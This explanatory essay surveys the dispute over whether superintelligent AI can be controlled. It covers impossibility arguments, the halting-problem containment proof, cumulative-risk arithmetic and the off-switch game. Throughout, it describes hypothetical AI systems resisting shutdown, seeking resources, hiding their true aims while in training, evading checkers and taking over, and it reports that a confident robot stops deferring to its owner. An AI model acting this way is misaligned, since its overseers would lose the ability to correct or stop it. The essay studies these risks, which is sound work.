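# The dispute over whether superintelligent AI can be controlled, and whether warnings about it are overstated

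## What is being argued about, and how the argument began

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies have said they intend to. For about seventy-five years, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that people might not be able to keep control of such a system, and that the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. Only a few people gave these warnings at first, but thousands have done so recently. Others with the same training think the warnings are premature or wrong, and some suspect the motives of those who give them.

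The dispute involves two questions. The technical question is whether people could control a superintelligence at all. The other is whether public warnings match the size, likelihood and nearness of the danger. Answering the first does not settle the second. A warning could be right that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable but wrong about how soon one will be built. And even if control is possible, disaster could still follow if nobody finds out how to achieve it in time.

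People hold all four combinations of views on whether superintelligence can be controlled and whether warnings about it are overstated. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that humans "could neither understand nor control", and he signed a 2025 call to prohibit it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes both Fry and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the same call but wants scientists to work out "how to design AI systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people". That plan makes sense only if he thinks such a design may exist. Some people who think the warnings are overstated also expect control to work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experts who think monitoring will catch and stop dangerous behaviour,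 and who therefore consider catastrophe implausible.

The remaining combination depends heavily on when superintelligence is expected to arrive. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, accepts that nobody knows how to give a very capable system the right goals, and calls it extremely risky to build one before somebody does. It nonetheless advises policymakers to spend most of their time on other AI problems, because superintelligence seemed remote. The main reason it gave was that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician, a claim that became outdated in little more than a year.

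### What the words mean

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how many things a system must do better than humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify because, although they can do things no single person could, they are worse than one person at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation. Bostrom left open whether the machine would be conscious. Under the definition in the press release for the 2025 prohibition call, a system need only outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. In the text accompanying the statement, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the wording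 is "essentially all". Estimates of how near superintelligence is depend on which definition is used, because a system could outperform humans at most tasks and still fail at things many people find easy.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long discussions of losing control seldom define control first. They define it broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. A farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook lacks control in this sense, because the farmer still goes hungry. Humanity could likewise lose control of something it cares about, such as its food supply, because a fairly stupid AI disrupted it, even if no machine gained control of anything. The dispute over superintelligence mostly concerns control in a narrower sense, the lasting ability of people to direct, correct or stop an AI system, whatever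 the system aims at. Chin and colleagues' observations that control comes in degrees and always belongs to somebody still apply, so one group may have control while another has lost it.

Alignment is separate from control. A system is aligned when its aims match what its developers or users intend. A taxi ride shows how one can exist without the other. Suppose the driver wants to run up the fare, but he stops when the passenger tells him to, and the doors open from the inside. The passenger has control without alignment. Now suppose the driver just wants to get the passenger home quickly, but only he can unlock the doors, and he can't hear the passenger through a thick glass screen. The passenger will probably get home, but can do nothing if the driver has misheard the address.

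Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, state the relation between alignment and control more strictly. They write that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable, while good enough safety measures might also hold an unaligned one. Alignment guarantees control only if the developer intends the system to stay correctable and succeeds completely. A developer who gets the aims nearly right and has no other way to stop the system does not have control. Uuk and colleagues also point out that more control for the developer can mean less for the user, as when a chatbot refuses an instruction because its training rules it out. They concede that researchers dispute whether any safety measures would be good enough for a highly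 capable system.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues add that regaining control must be impossible or extremely costly, which excludes a chatbot that misbehaves briefly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both cases in which people passively cede control and cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Bengio and colleagues attribute experts' disagreement about how likely loss of control is to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave,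 and where people will use them.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. AI could cause such a catastrophe if people lost control of it, or if they deliberately used it to make weapons. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. Axios collected some of these estimates in *Here's how AI could kill us all* in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon and other researchers at the AI company Anthropic had publicly raised the alarm. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

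These people define the outcome differently. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hinton himself says that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The difference between his figure and Amodei's is therefore probably meaningless, but Yampolskiy's and LeCun's are too far apart for any plausible difference in definitions to explain.

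### From Turing to the call for a prohibition

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave two talks on machine intelligence. In one he reasoned that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places this remark near the start of a timeline of such ideas. Turing said little about how this would happen, only that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In the other talk he said that even if people kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. He expected all this within a thousand years, if it came at all. Historians still argue about how far he was joking, since he took the idea of machines in charge from Samuel Butler's satirical novel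 *Erewhon* and predicted that the opposition would come from intellectuals afraid for their jobs.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a proper argument in 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. This process, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems, is now called recursive self-improvement. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the loop follows from Good's definition but an explosion does not. An explosion also requires each improvement to increase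 the machine's ability to find the next one by more than it increases the difficulty of finding it.

Good is famous for calling this machine the last invention that people need ever make. A Gizmodo article notes that people who quote the line often drop its final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also leave out the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good saw the control problem even though he did not oppose the technology. His condition is also circular, because the machine's advice on how to control it would help only if the machine were already cooperative.

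Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the worry to a wide audience. It drew on instrumental convergence, a thesis he had set out two years earlier, which holds that systems with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The standard illustration, which Brookings retells, is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. It need not be malicious or conscious. It takes resources from every other use because more resources mean more clips. When people try to stop it, it acts to protect itself because it can't make clips if it is stopped, and it probably wins because it is much smarter than they are.

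Brookings accepts the objection that AI models are tools with only the purposes people build into them, but argues that a badly described purpose is enough to cause problems. When developers rewarded an agent for points in a computer race, it went round in circles collecting points and never finished. The general thesis also has some mathematical support. Uuk and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that, for agents that learn from rewards, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The result concerns optimal behaviour, which the systems that companies actually train may or may not come close to.

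In the same year as Bostrom's book, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned that who controls AI matters most in the short run, but that its long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". Musk soon gave $10 million for research on the problem.

The best-known reply came in February 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared trying to prevent evil AI with trying to combat overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years but which no one could work on productively now. He didn't see how the software of the time could lead to anything dangerous. He said translation programs had read far more English and Chinese than any human could in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so people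 must learn very differently. He worried instead about jobs. In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), he repeated the Mars comparison but granted that the problem might one day arise.

Ng argued that superintelligence was far off, not that people could control it. That is the part of his case that has held up worst. Machine translation has improved greatly since 2015, though by training on even more text, so his point about how humans learn may hold up better than the forecast he based on it. He also talked about sentience and about software turning evil, but neither Good's argument nor Bostrom's depends on these.

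By 2023, people were issuing the warnings jointly. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May, another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell among the signatories. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head three of the companies building the technology, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

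The sentence includes no probability, date, or position on whether control is possible. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sincerely sign it. The press release's headline made a stronger claim than the signatories had. It described the risk itself as "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the sentence compares only the priority of dealing with it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much larger demand. Its new statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists holds that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. The statement does not specify who would judge the consensus or how much public support would count as strong. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the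 right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Hardin's list of notable signatories includes none of the three company heads who had signed in 2023.

Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", merely a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description is fair if scientists could one day meet the first condition, but for Fry and others who believe control is impossible, the condition can never be met and the prohibition is permanent. Both camps could sign the text because it leaves open whether superintelligent AI can be controlled.

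As of December 2026, the loop Good described has at least partly started. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

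## The view that superintelligence cannot be controlled

The word "impossible" has two meanings in this dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and probably the best-known person to predict catastrophe, once distinguished a mathematical proof of impossibility from the feeling that "I can't see any way to do that", and said he had only ever meant the feeling. Yampolskiy (2020) quotes this remark in *On Controllability of AI* and then tries to provide such a proof.

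The two meanings lead to different policies. If control is impossible in principle, research can't help, and the only safe course is never to build a superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy draws that conclusion. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he said a pause would not be enough and called for a permanent ban, though he would allow narrow systems for particular problems, such as curing a disease.

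If superintelligence cannot be controlled with present methods but might be with better ones, it makes sense to wait for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) calls for a halt, led by the United States and China, until developers can proceed safely, which could take decades. Yudkowsky has said that he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing. Most people who expect extinction seem to claim only that control is out of reach for now. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reviews expert statements and describes this group's core thesis as a claim about timing: the world is not on track to have techniques for controlling superintelligence by the time it is built.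 If companies are about to build it anyway, this claim is hardly less alarming than the claim that control is impossible.

### Stopping the car

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, worked on AI safety for almost a decade before he decided that control was impossible. He points out that computer scientists normally check that a problem can be solved before they spend money on it, and he could find no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem can be. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He grants that some cases are easy, such as a noughts-and-crosses program, which anyone can verify from its source code.

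His paper distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it has some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it believes a workout would do them good.

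The car looks after the passenger better, and the passenger decides less, with each step from the highway to the gym. "Humanity is either protected or respected, but not both," Yampolskiy writes. Explicit control is dangerous because people give careless, contradictory or malicious orders. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey that Yampolskiy co-wrote, notes that control is not enough for safety because people often make unsafe choices. Delegated control is not control in the sense used here, because a passenger who would rather go home has no say. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either.

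Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy uses this proposal to show how badly delegated control could go. He objects that the AI would serve some future, improved humanity, whose values might horrify the people alive now.

To prove that safe explicit control is impossible, he gives the machine the order "Disobey!" Whether the machine obeys or disobeys, it has disobeyed, so there is at least one order that no machine can follow. This is correct but proves very little, because a human soldier can't follow that order either, and armies still control soldiers. A car that ignores "Disobey!" but stops whenever somebody presses the brake is under control in the sense that matters here.

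The trade-off between safety and control is a better argument, but it is weaker than Yampolskiy claims. A car could head for the rest stop by default and still stop immediately if the passenger insists. Similarly, people could let a system use its judgement most of the time while keeping the power to overrule it. Some trade-off remains, because a person who overrules a system with much better judgement will usually make things worse.

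### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy is better known for comparing permanent safety to perpetual motion. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's 2024 *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks him how likely superintelligence is to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy answers that to prevent that, people would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug on the first try, then keep it that way for a century or more. He adds that someone whose password is stolen can get a new one, but nobody gets a second chance after extinction. He agrees that defenders can keep up for a while. But he says the system keeps learning, modifying itself and encountering malicious people, and an attacker needs to find only one hole.

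Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break arguments from Fridman's podcast into their premises. They found that Yampolskiy's argument depends on the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely. That seems true, but his stated premise that permanent safety requires zero bugs is doubtful. Most bugs don't cause disasters, and engineers build aircraft so that one part can fail without the plane crashing. Fridman similarly objects that there is a big leap from an AI doing something unintended to an AI killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replies that today's failures are small only because today's systems can't do much damage. That is a good answer about how bad the worst failure could be, but it doesn't show how often such failures would happen.

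The comparison with perpetual motion also assumes what it is supposed to show. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion machines because the laws of thermodynamics apply to every machine, but no known law rules out lasting control of a more intelligent system. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, gives probably the best reply, which Yampolskiy himself quotes. Christiano argues that people often fail at first on problems that turn out to be solvable, so early failures are weak evidence of impossibility unless they lead to a proof of it.

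Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can have both safety and control "with 100% certainty", and that anything less is not enough when all of humanity is at stake. According to him, some colleagues reply that everyone knows no software is perfectly safe. They are accepting his first claim. The second is much harder to accept, because it rules out a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe as well as a one-in-two chance, and hardly anyone would treat those risks alike.

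### A proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a real impossibility theorem. It builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. This prediction task is called the halting problem. Suppose a perfect predictor existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of the prediction, running forever if it is predicted to stop and stopping if it is predicted to run forever. The prediction would be wrong, so no perfect predictor can exist.

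Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would make a perfect halting predictor:

1. Suppose a harm-checker exists that takes any program and any input, always gives an answer, and is always right about whether running that program would harm people.
2. Pick any program T, with any input, and ask whether T halts.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T in isolation, so that this stage can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful.
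4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful stage only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T halts, and never does if T runs forever.
5. Without running HaltHarm, give it to the harm-checker. The answer "harmful" means that T halts, and "harmless" means that it doesn't.
6. This would work for every T, so the harm-checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that nothing can, so there is no such harm-checker.

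Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example of a program that defeats checkers. It searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unsolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, is that no such number exists, so anyone who certified that the program will never open the safe would have proved the conjecture. Pérez-Acle also shows that watching programs run will eventually catch every one that opens the safe, but cannot establish that a program that hasn't opened it yet never will.

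To apply their argument about programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input would be as complex as the state of the world. Containing it would then mean checking every possible program. The Max Planck Society, where two of them worked, announced the result as *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

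The theorem doesn't support that headline. The best reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which takes the dangers of AI seriously. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Likewise, no procedure can check every program, but engineers regularly prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote to be checkable. CSER adds that developers could build a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

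Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software, works only for very restricted programs, and that a machine restricted enough to verify would be useless against epidemics or poverty. But their argument has two more gaps. One is that it doesn't separate running any program from letting any program act on the world. The first stage of HaltHarm, for example, can run any program without hurting anyone.

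The other gap is in the definition of containment, which requires a checker to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The theorem therefore rules out only perfect safety with no loss of usefulness. A more cautious checker could refuse every program it can't clear. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would also refuse some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any reliable list of permitted programs must leave out some safe ones, and that a gatekeeper can still do useful work with such a list.

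Supporters and critics have since argued about how much a checkable design could achieve. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but suggest building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a superintelligence would change itself. He grants that people might verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no general method can determine whether it will stay safe after its next change. He also does not think a second AI could do the checking, because a supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would have to be one too, and would need its own supervisor.

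His theorem again covers all systems at once, so it doesn't rule out a system that changes itself only after proving that the new version is still safe. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as a loss of generality, and rightly, since the system would have to give up any improvement it couldn't prove safe. Nobody knows whether a system limited in this way could still become a superintelligence. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) suggests another limit, which is that some individual cases contain too much information for a given proof system to certify, regardless of computing power.

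The theorem does not rule out control, but that offers little reassurance about the AI that companies are building now. CSER concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a mathematical definition of harm to humans for the sake of argument, but nobody has one, and nobody built today's large language models to be checkable. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the troublesome ones are rare unless somebody constructs them on purpose, but a superintelligence that wanted to get past a checker might construct one.

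Alfonseca and colleagues reach a more modest conclusion than their title suggests. They write that, in the best case, people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They point out that nobody can prove a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day.

### How small risks add up

An error rate that looks negligible can become serious over many trials. Suppose a safeguard works 99.9% of the time, and the world depends on it 1,000 times. If the trials are independent, the chance that it never fails is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 5,000 trials, it is below 1%. In general, if each trial has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows for any fixed p, however small. A trial might be a new model, a round of self-modification or a day of operation. Yampolskiy's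 claim that people can keep up for a while but not indefinitely rests on this arithmetic.

The conclusion changes if the risk falls over time. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds about 2%, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero.

| What happens to a yearly risk that starts at 1% | Total risk over 10 years | Total risk over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
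| It grows by a tenth each year | 15% | 100% |
| It stays the same | 10% | 63% |
| It falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its first value, and so on | 3% | 5% |
| It halves each year | 2% | 2% |

With the slower decline, catastrophe becomes certain in the end, but its cumulative probability is still only about 13% after a million years, so the claim that control will eventually fail can be true and hardly matter.

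People who think control is impossible reject the assumption that the yearly risk will fall fast enough, because they expect it to rise as the gap in intelligence widens. They can also point out that the relevant risk comes from all such systems in the world, not just one. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that someone could take a program with proven safety features, remove them and distribute the result. Even if the leading company gets safer each year, the total risk could rise as more people become able to build such systems. This is a strong argument that good engineering in one place is not enough, though it leaves open whether laws and security could stop other people from building or distributing unsafe systems.

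People who expect control to last reject the assumption that the risk stays constant, because engineers learn from failures. Many also deny that a failure would be final. Yann LeCun, for example, predicts that countermeasures will appear as they always have. The trials also may not be independent. If engineers are 99.9% sure that a design is sound, and a sound design never fails, the chance of getting through 1,000 trials is still 99.9%, because the trials all succeed or fail together. But shared designs are also dangerous, because every copy has the same flaws.

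Yudkowsky once said that a proof of impossibility would have to show that nobody can build an AI whose total probability of failure, over many rounds of self-modification, stays below a low limit. In his view, showing that some risk always remains would not be enough. Neither Yampolskiy nor Alfonseca and colleagues have shown that no such AI can be built. A risk can last forever without making catastrophe likely, as the halving example shows, though the example doesn't show that real risks will fall.

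### Grown, with aims nobody chose

The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, doesn't need an impossibility theorem. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their central claim is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The law and security site Lawfare quotes the full thesis, which applies to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques". The book's title omits this condition, so a reader who knows only the title could easily think that Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Yampolskiy.

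Their argument begins with the observation that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". As Scher and colleagues explain, engineers set up an automatic training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Researchers can find some patterns in the weights that go with particular inputs or outputs, but nobody can tell from them why the system made a certain choice, or edit them by hand to give it a particular goal.

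Training also selects for behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Natural selection, for example, favoured a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy, but humans later invented sweeteners with no calories. The taste had led their ancestors to energy only because those sweeteners did not exist. Similarly, an AI whose aims seem to match its developers' may turn out to have different ones once it has new options. A system clever enough to recognise that it is in training has a further reason to behave well, whatever its aims, because developers would otherwise change or discard it.

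If instrumental convergence holds, an AI with even slightly wrong aims would seek resources and resist being switched off, and if it were far more capable than people, it would succeed. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, made the related point in 2023 that the usual training methods depend on people supervising the AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, reproduces his statement.

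The last part of the argument is that there is only one chance to get it right. Adler, in a review also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions on Earth, so the first real test is the landing itself, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because of something its builders had not anticipated. Rocket scientists can at least rely on precise engineering. AI developers can test safeguards only on systems too weak to take over, so the first real test comes with the first system that could.

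Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that a book with such a title should be full of evidence, but that it offers stories instead. The charge that the case is unfalsifiable has some force. If a model misbehaves, that seems to confirm that training produces the wrong aims, but good behavior is no reassurance, because the model may be too weak to rebel or smart enough to wait. Still, a prediction can be true even if it is impossible to test safely, and researchers can test some steps in the argument separately. They can check whether training gives models aims that nobody intended, and whether safeguards that hold for one model still hold for a stronger one. Experiments on present models provide evidence on both questions, though not yet about a superintelligence.

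Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book does not fully explain some of its premises. The claim that there is only one chance needs more explanation than it usually gets. However slowly AI improves, some system must be the first that could take over. But if that system is only a little more capable than the one before, tests on its predecessor are informative, and developers will have had years of smaller failures to learn from. If AI systems improve themselves from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks, developers can learn much less from those tests. The one-chance argument is therefore much stronger for people who expect a sudden jump.

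Yudkowsky is less certain of catastrophe than his book's title suggests. The book's website corrects Hinton's claim that Yudkowsky is 99.999% sure of it, calling that "an insane degree of confidence". Fridman introduced Yampolskiy as someone whose estimate is even higher than 99.999%. The difference makes sense if Yampolskiy thinks nobody could ever solve the problem and Yudkowsky thinks people probably won't solve it in time.

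### The slow chief executive

Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster because a superintelligent AI will have the wrong aims, but Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks people would lose control even if its aims were right. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, says Aguirre's paper "Control Inversion" gets at "some of the hardest parts of AI safety". "Control Inversion" argues that AI gives people power while it is a tool, but takes power from them as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous.

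According to the paper's summary, meaningful control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre then imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. During the executive's five-day week, the staff work 250 days, or about a working year. Every report is out of date before the executive has finished reading it. Even perfectly loyal staff have to make nearly all the decisions themselves, and the executive ends up approving things that happened long ago. If the staff want something different from the executive, they have plenty of time to arrange it.

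Competition makes it harder to keep control. A company that waits for a human to approve each decision will lose business to one that doesn't, so people hand over control even if no machine tries to take it. Aguirre therefore expects that the first company or country to build a superintelligence would not possess it for long.

A superintelligence's complexity is a separate difficulty from its speed. Yampolskiy cites a theorem by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He argues that people can't model a superintelligence and so can't control it. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and a much cruder one is often enough. A circuit breaker contains no model of the appliances in a house, yet it cuts the power faster than any person could. Automatic limits like this also answer part of the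 argument from speed. However, a circuit breaker works because nothing is trying to get around it, and Aguirre's first argument is that a superintelligence with different goals would try to get around its limits.

The AI researchers Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had already given the best reply to that, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes. They agree that controlling a much more intelligent system that is trying to escape may be nearly impossible. But they argue that people design the system and so can choose its goals, and that greater intelligence is no threat in a system that only tries to help. This would remove the conflict if developers knew how to choose a system's goals, but Yudkowsky and Soares say present methods don't allow that. Even if developers did know how, people would be like the slow chief executive, with loyal staff but very little say. Whether that counts as a catastrophe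 depends on whether people care about being in charge or only about the results.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre had argued for preventing the development of superintelligence, but "Control Inversion" recommends no policy and doesn't claim that control is impossible in principle. It says developers might achieve control with formally verified systems if they took extreme care and expanded the systems' capabilities gradually, but that this would require "a near-complete reversal of current priorities and practices".

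## The view that control is possible but not yet achieved

Many researchers agree with Aguirre that present priorities won't produce a superintelligence people can control, but think different priorities might. They disagree about what is missing. Stuart Russell thinks developers give machines the wrong kind of goal, while Yoshua Bengio thinks they are building the wrong kind of machine. The leading AI companies want AI systems to do much of the alignment research that people haven't managed to do. In 2026, many of those companies' staff, and then several of their leaders, said development might also have to slow down while that research catches up.

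### A gardener who isn't sure about the tree

Russell objects to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers specify a goal and the machine pursues it. If they specify it badly, the machine has a reason to stop them from fixing it. He would rather build machines whose only goal is to satisfy people's wishes, but that start out uncertain what those wishes are. When somebody reaches for the off switch, such a machine learns that it was probably about to do something that person doesn't want.

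*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two other colleagues, uses game theory to model this idea with one robot and one human. The robot moves first. It can act at once, before the human can stop it; it can switch itself off; or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot is a gardener deciding whether to cut down an old tree. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner would be glad, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the owner would be horrified, which is worth −20. The robot's only goal is the best outcome for the owner. Cutting the tree down at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, and the owner always judges correctly, the tree comes down only when the owner will be glad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot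 therefore asks, because asking has the highest expected value.

This holds for any numbers. If U is the unknown value of the action, asking a perfect judge is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than zero or the average of U. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

Real owners make mistakes. If this one gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, asking is still the best option, worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8. But if the robot watches the owner for a year and becomes 90% sure that the tree should be cut down, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7. Cutting the tree down is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the robot does it without asking.

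| Robot's confidence that the owner wants the tree gone | Cut it down now | Ask an owner who is always right | Ask an owner who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 6.9 |

With the fallible owner, the robot stops asking once it is more than about 82% sure. At 90% confidence, asking is worthwhile only if the owner errs less than about 18% of the time. At 99% confidence, asking even a perfect owner adds only 0.2. The game also ignores the owner's time, and counting it would make asking much less worthwhile with an owner as slow as Aguirre's chief executive.

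Later work on the off-switch game found the same tension. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is very sure what people want, and knows that they are irrational, has less reason to let them switch it off, while a very unsure robot is safe but too inefficient to be useful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot information about their preferences, which the robot must interpret. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational, but if the human's rationality is limited, the robot keeps the switch only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since the gardener still has 10% of its doubts when it picks up the saw.

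Critics conclude that a machine's incentive to defer will probably disappear just when people need it. As the machine learns what people want, it loses the uncertainty that gave it a reason to defer, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. A superintelligence would presumably learn fast and spot human mistakes easily, so both numbers in the example would change in ways that weaken the incentive.

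This is a problem only if the robot's confidence is unjustified. If the 90% figure is right, the owner does better with a robot that doesn't ask. But if the robot has misread the owner and the true figure is still 60%, cutting down the tree leaves the owner worse off by 2 on average, whereas asking would have left the owner better off by 1.8. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the machine is wrong about them, but a confident machine will act without asking in those cases.

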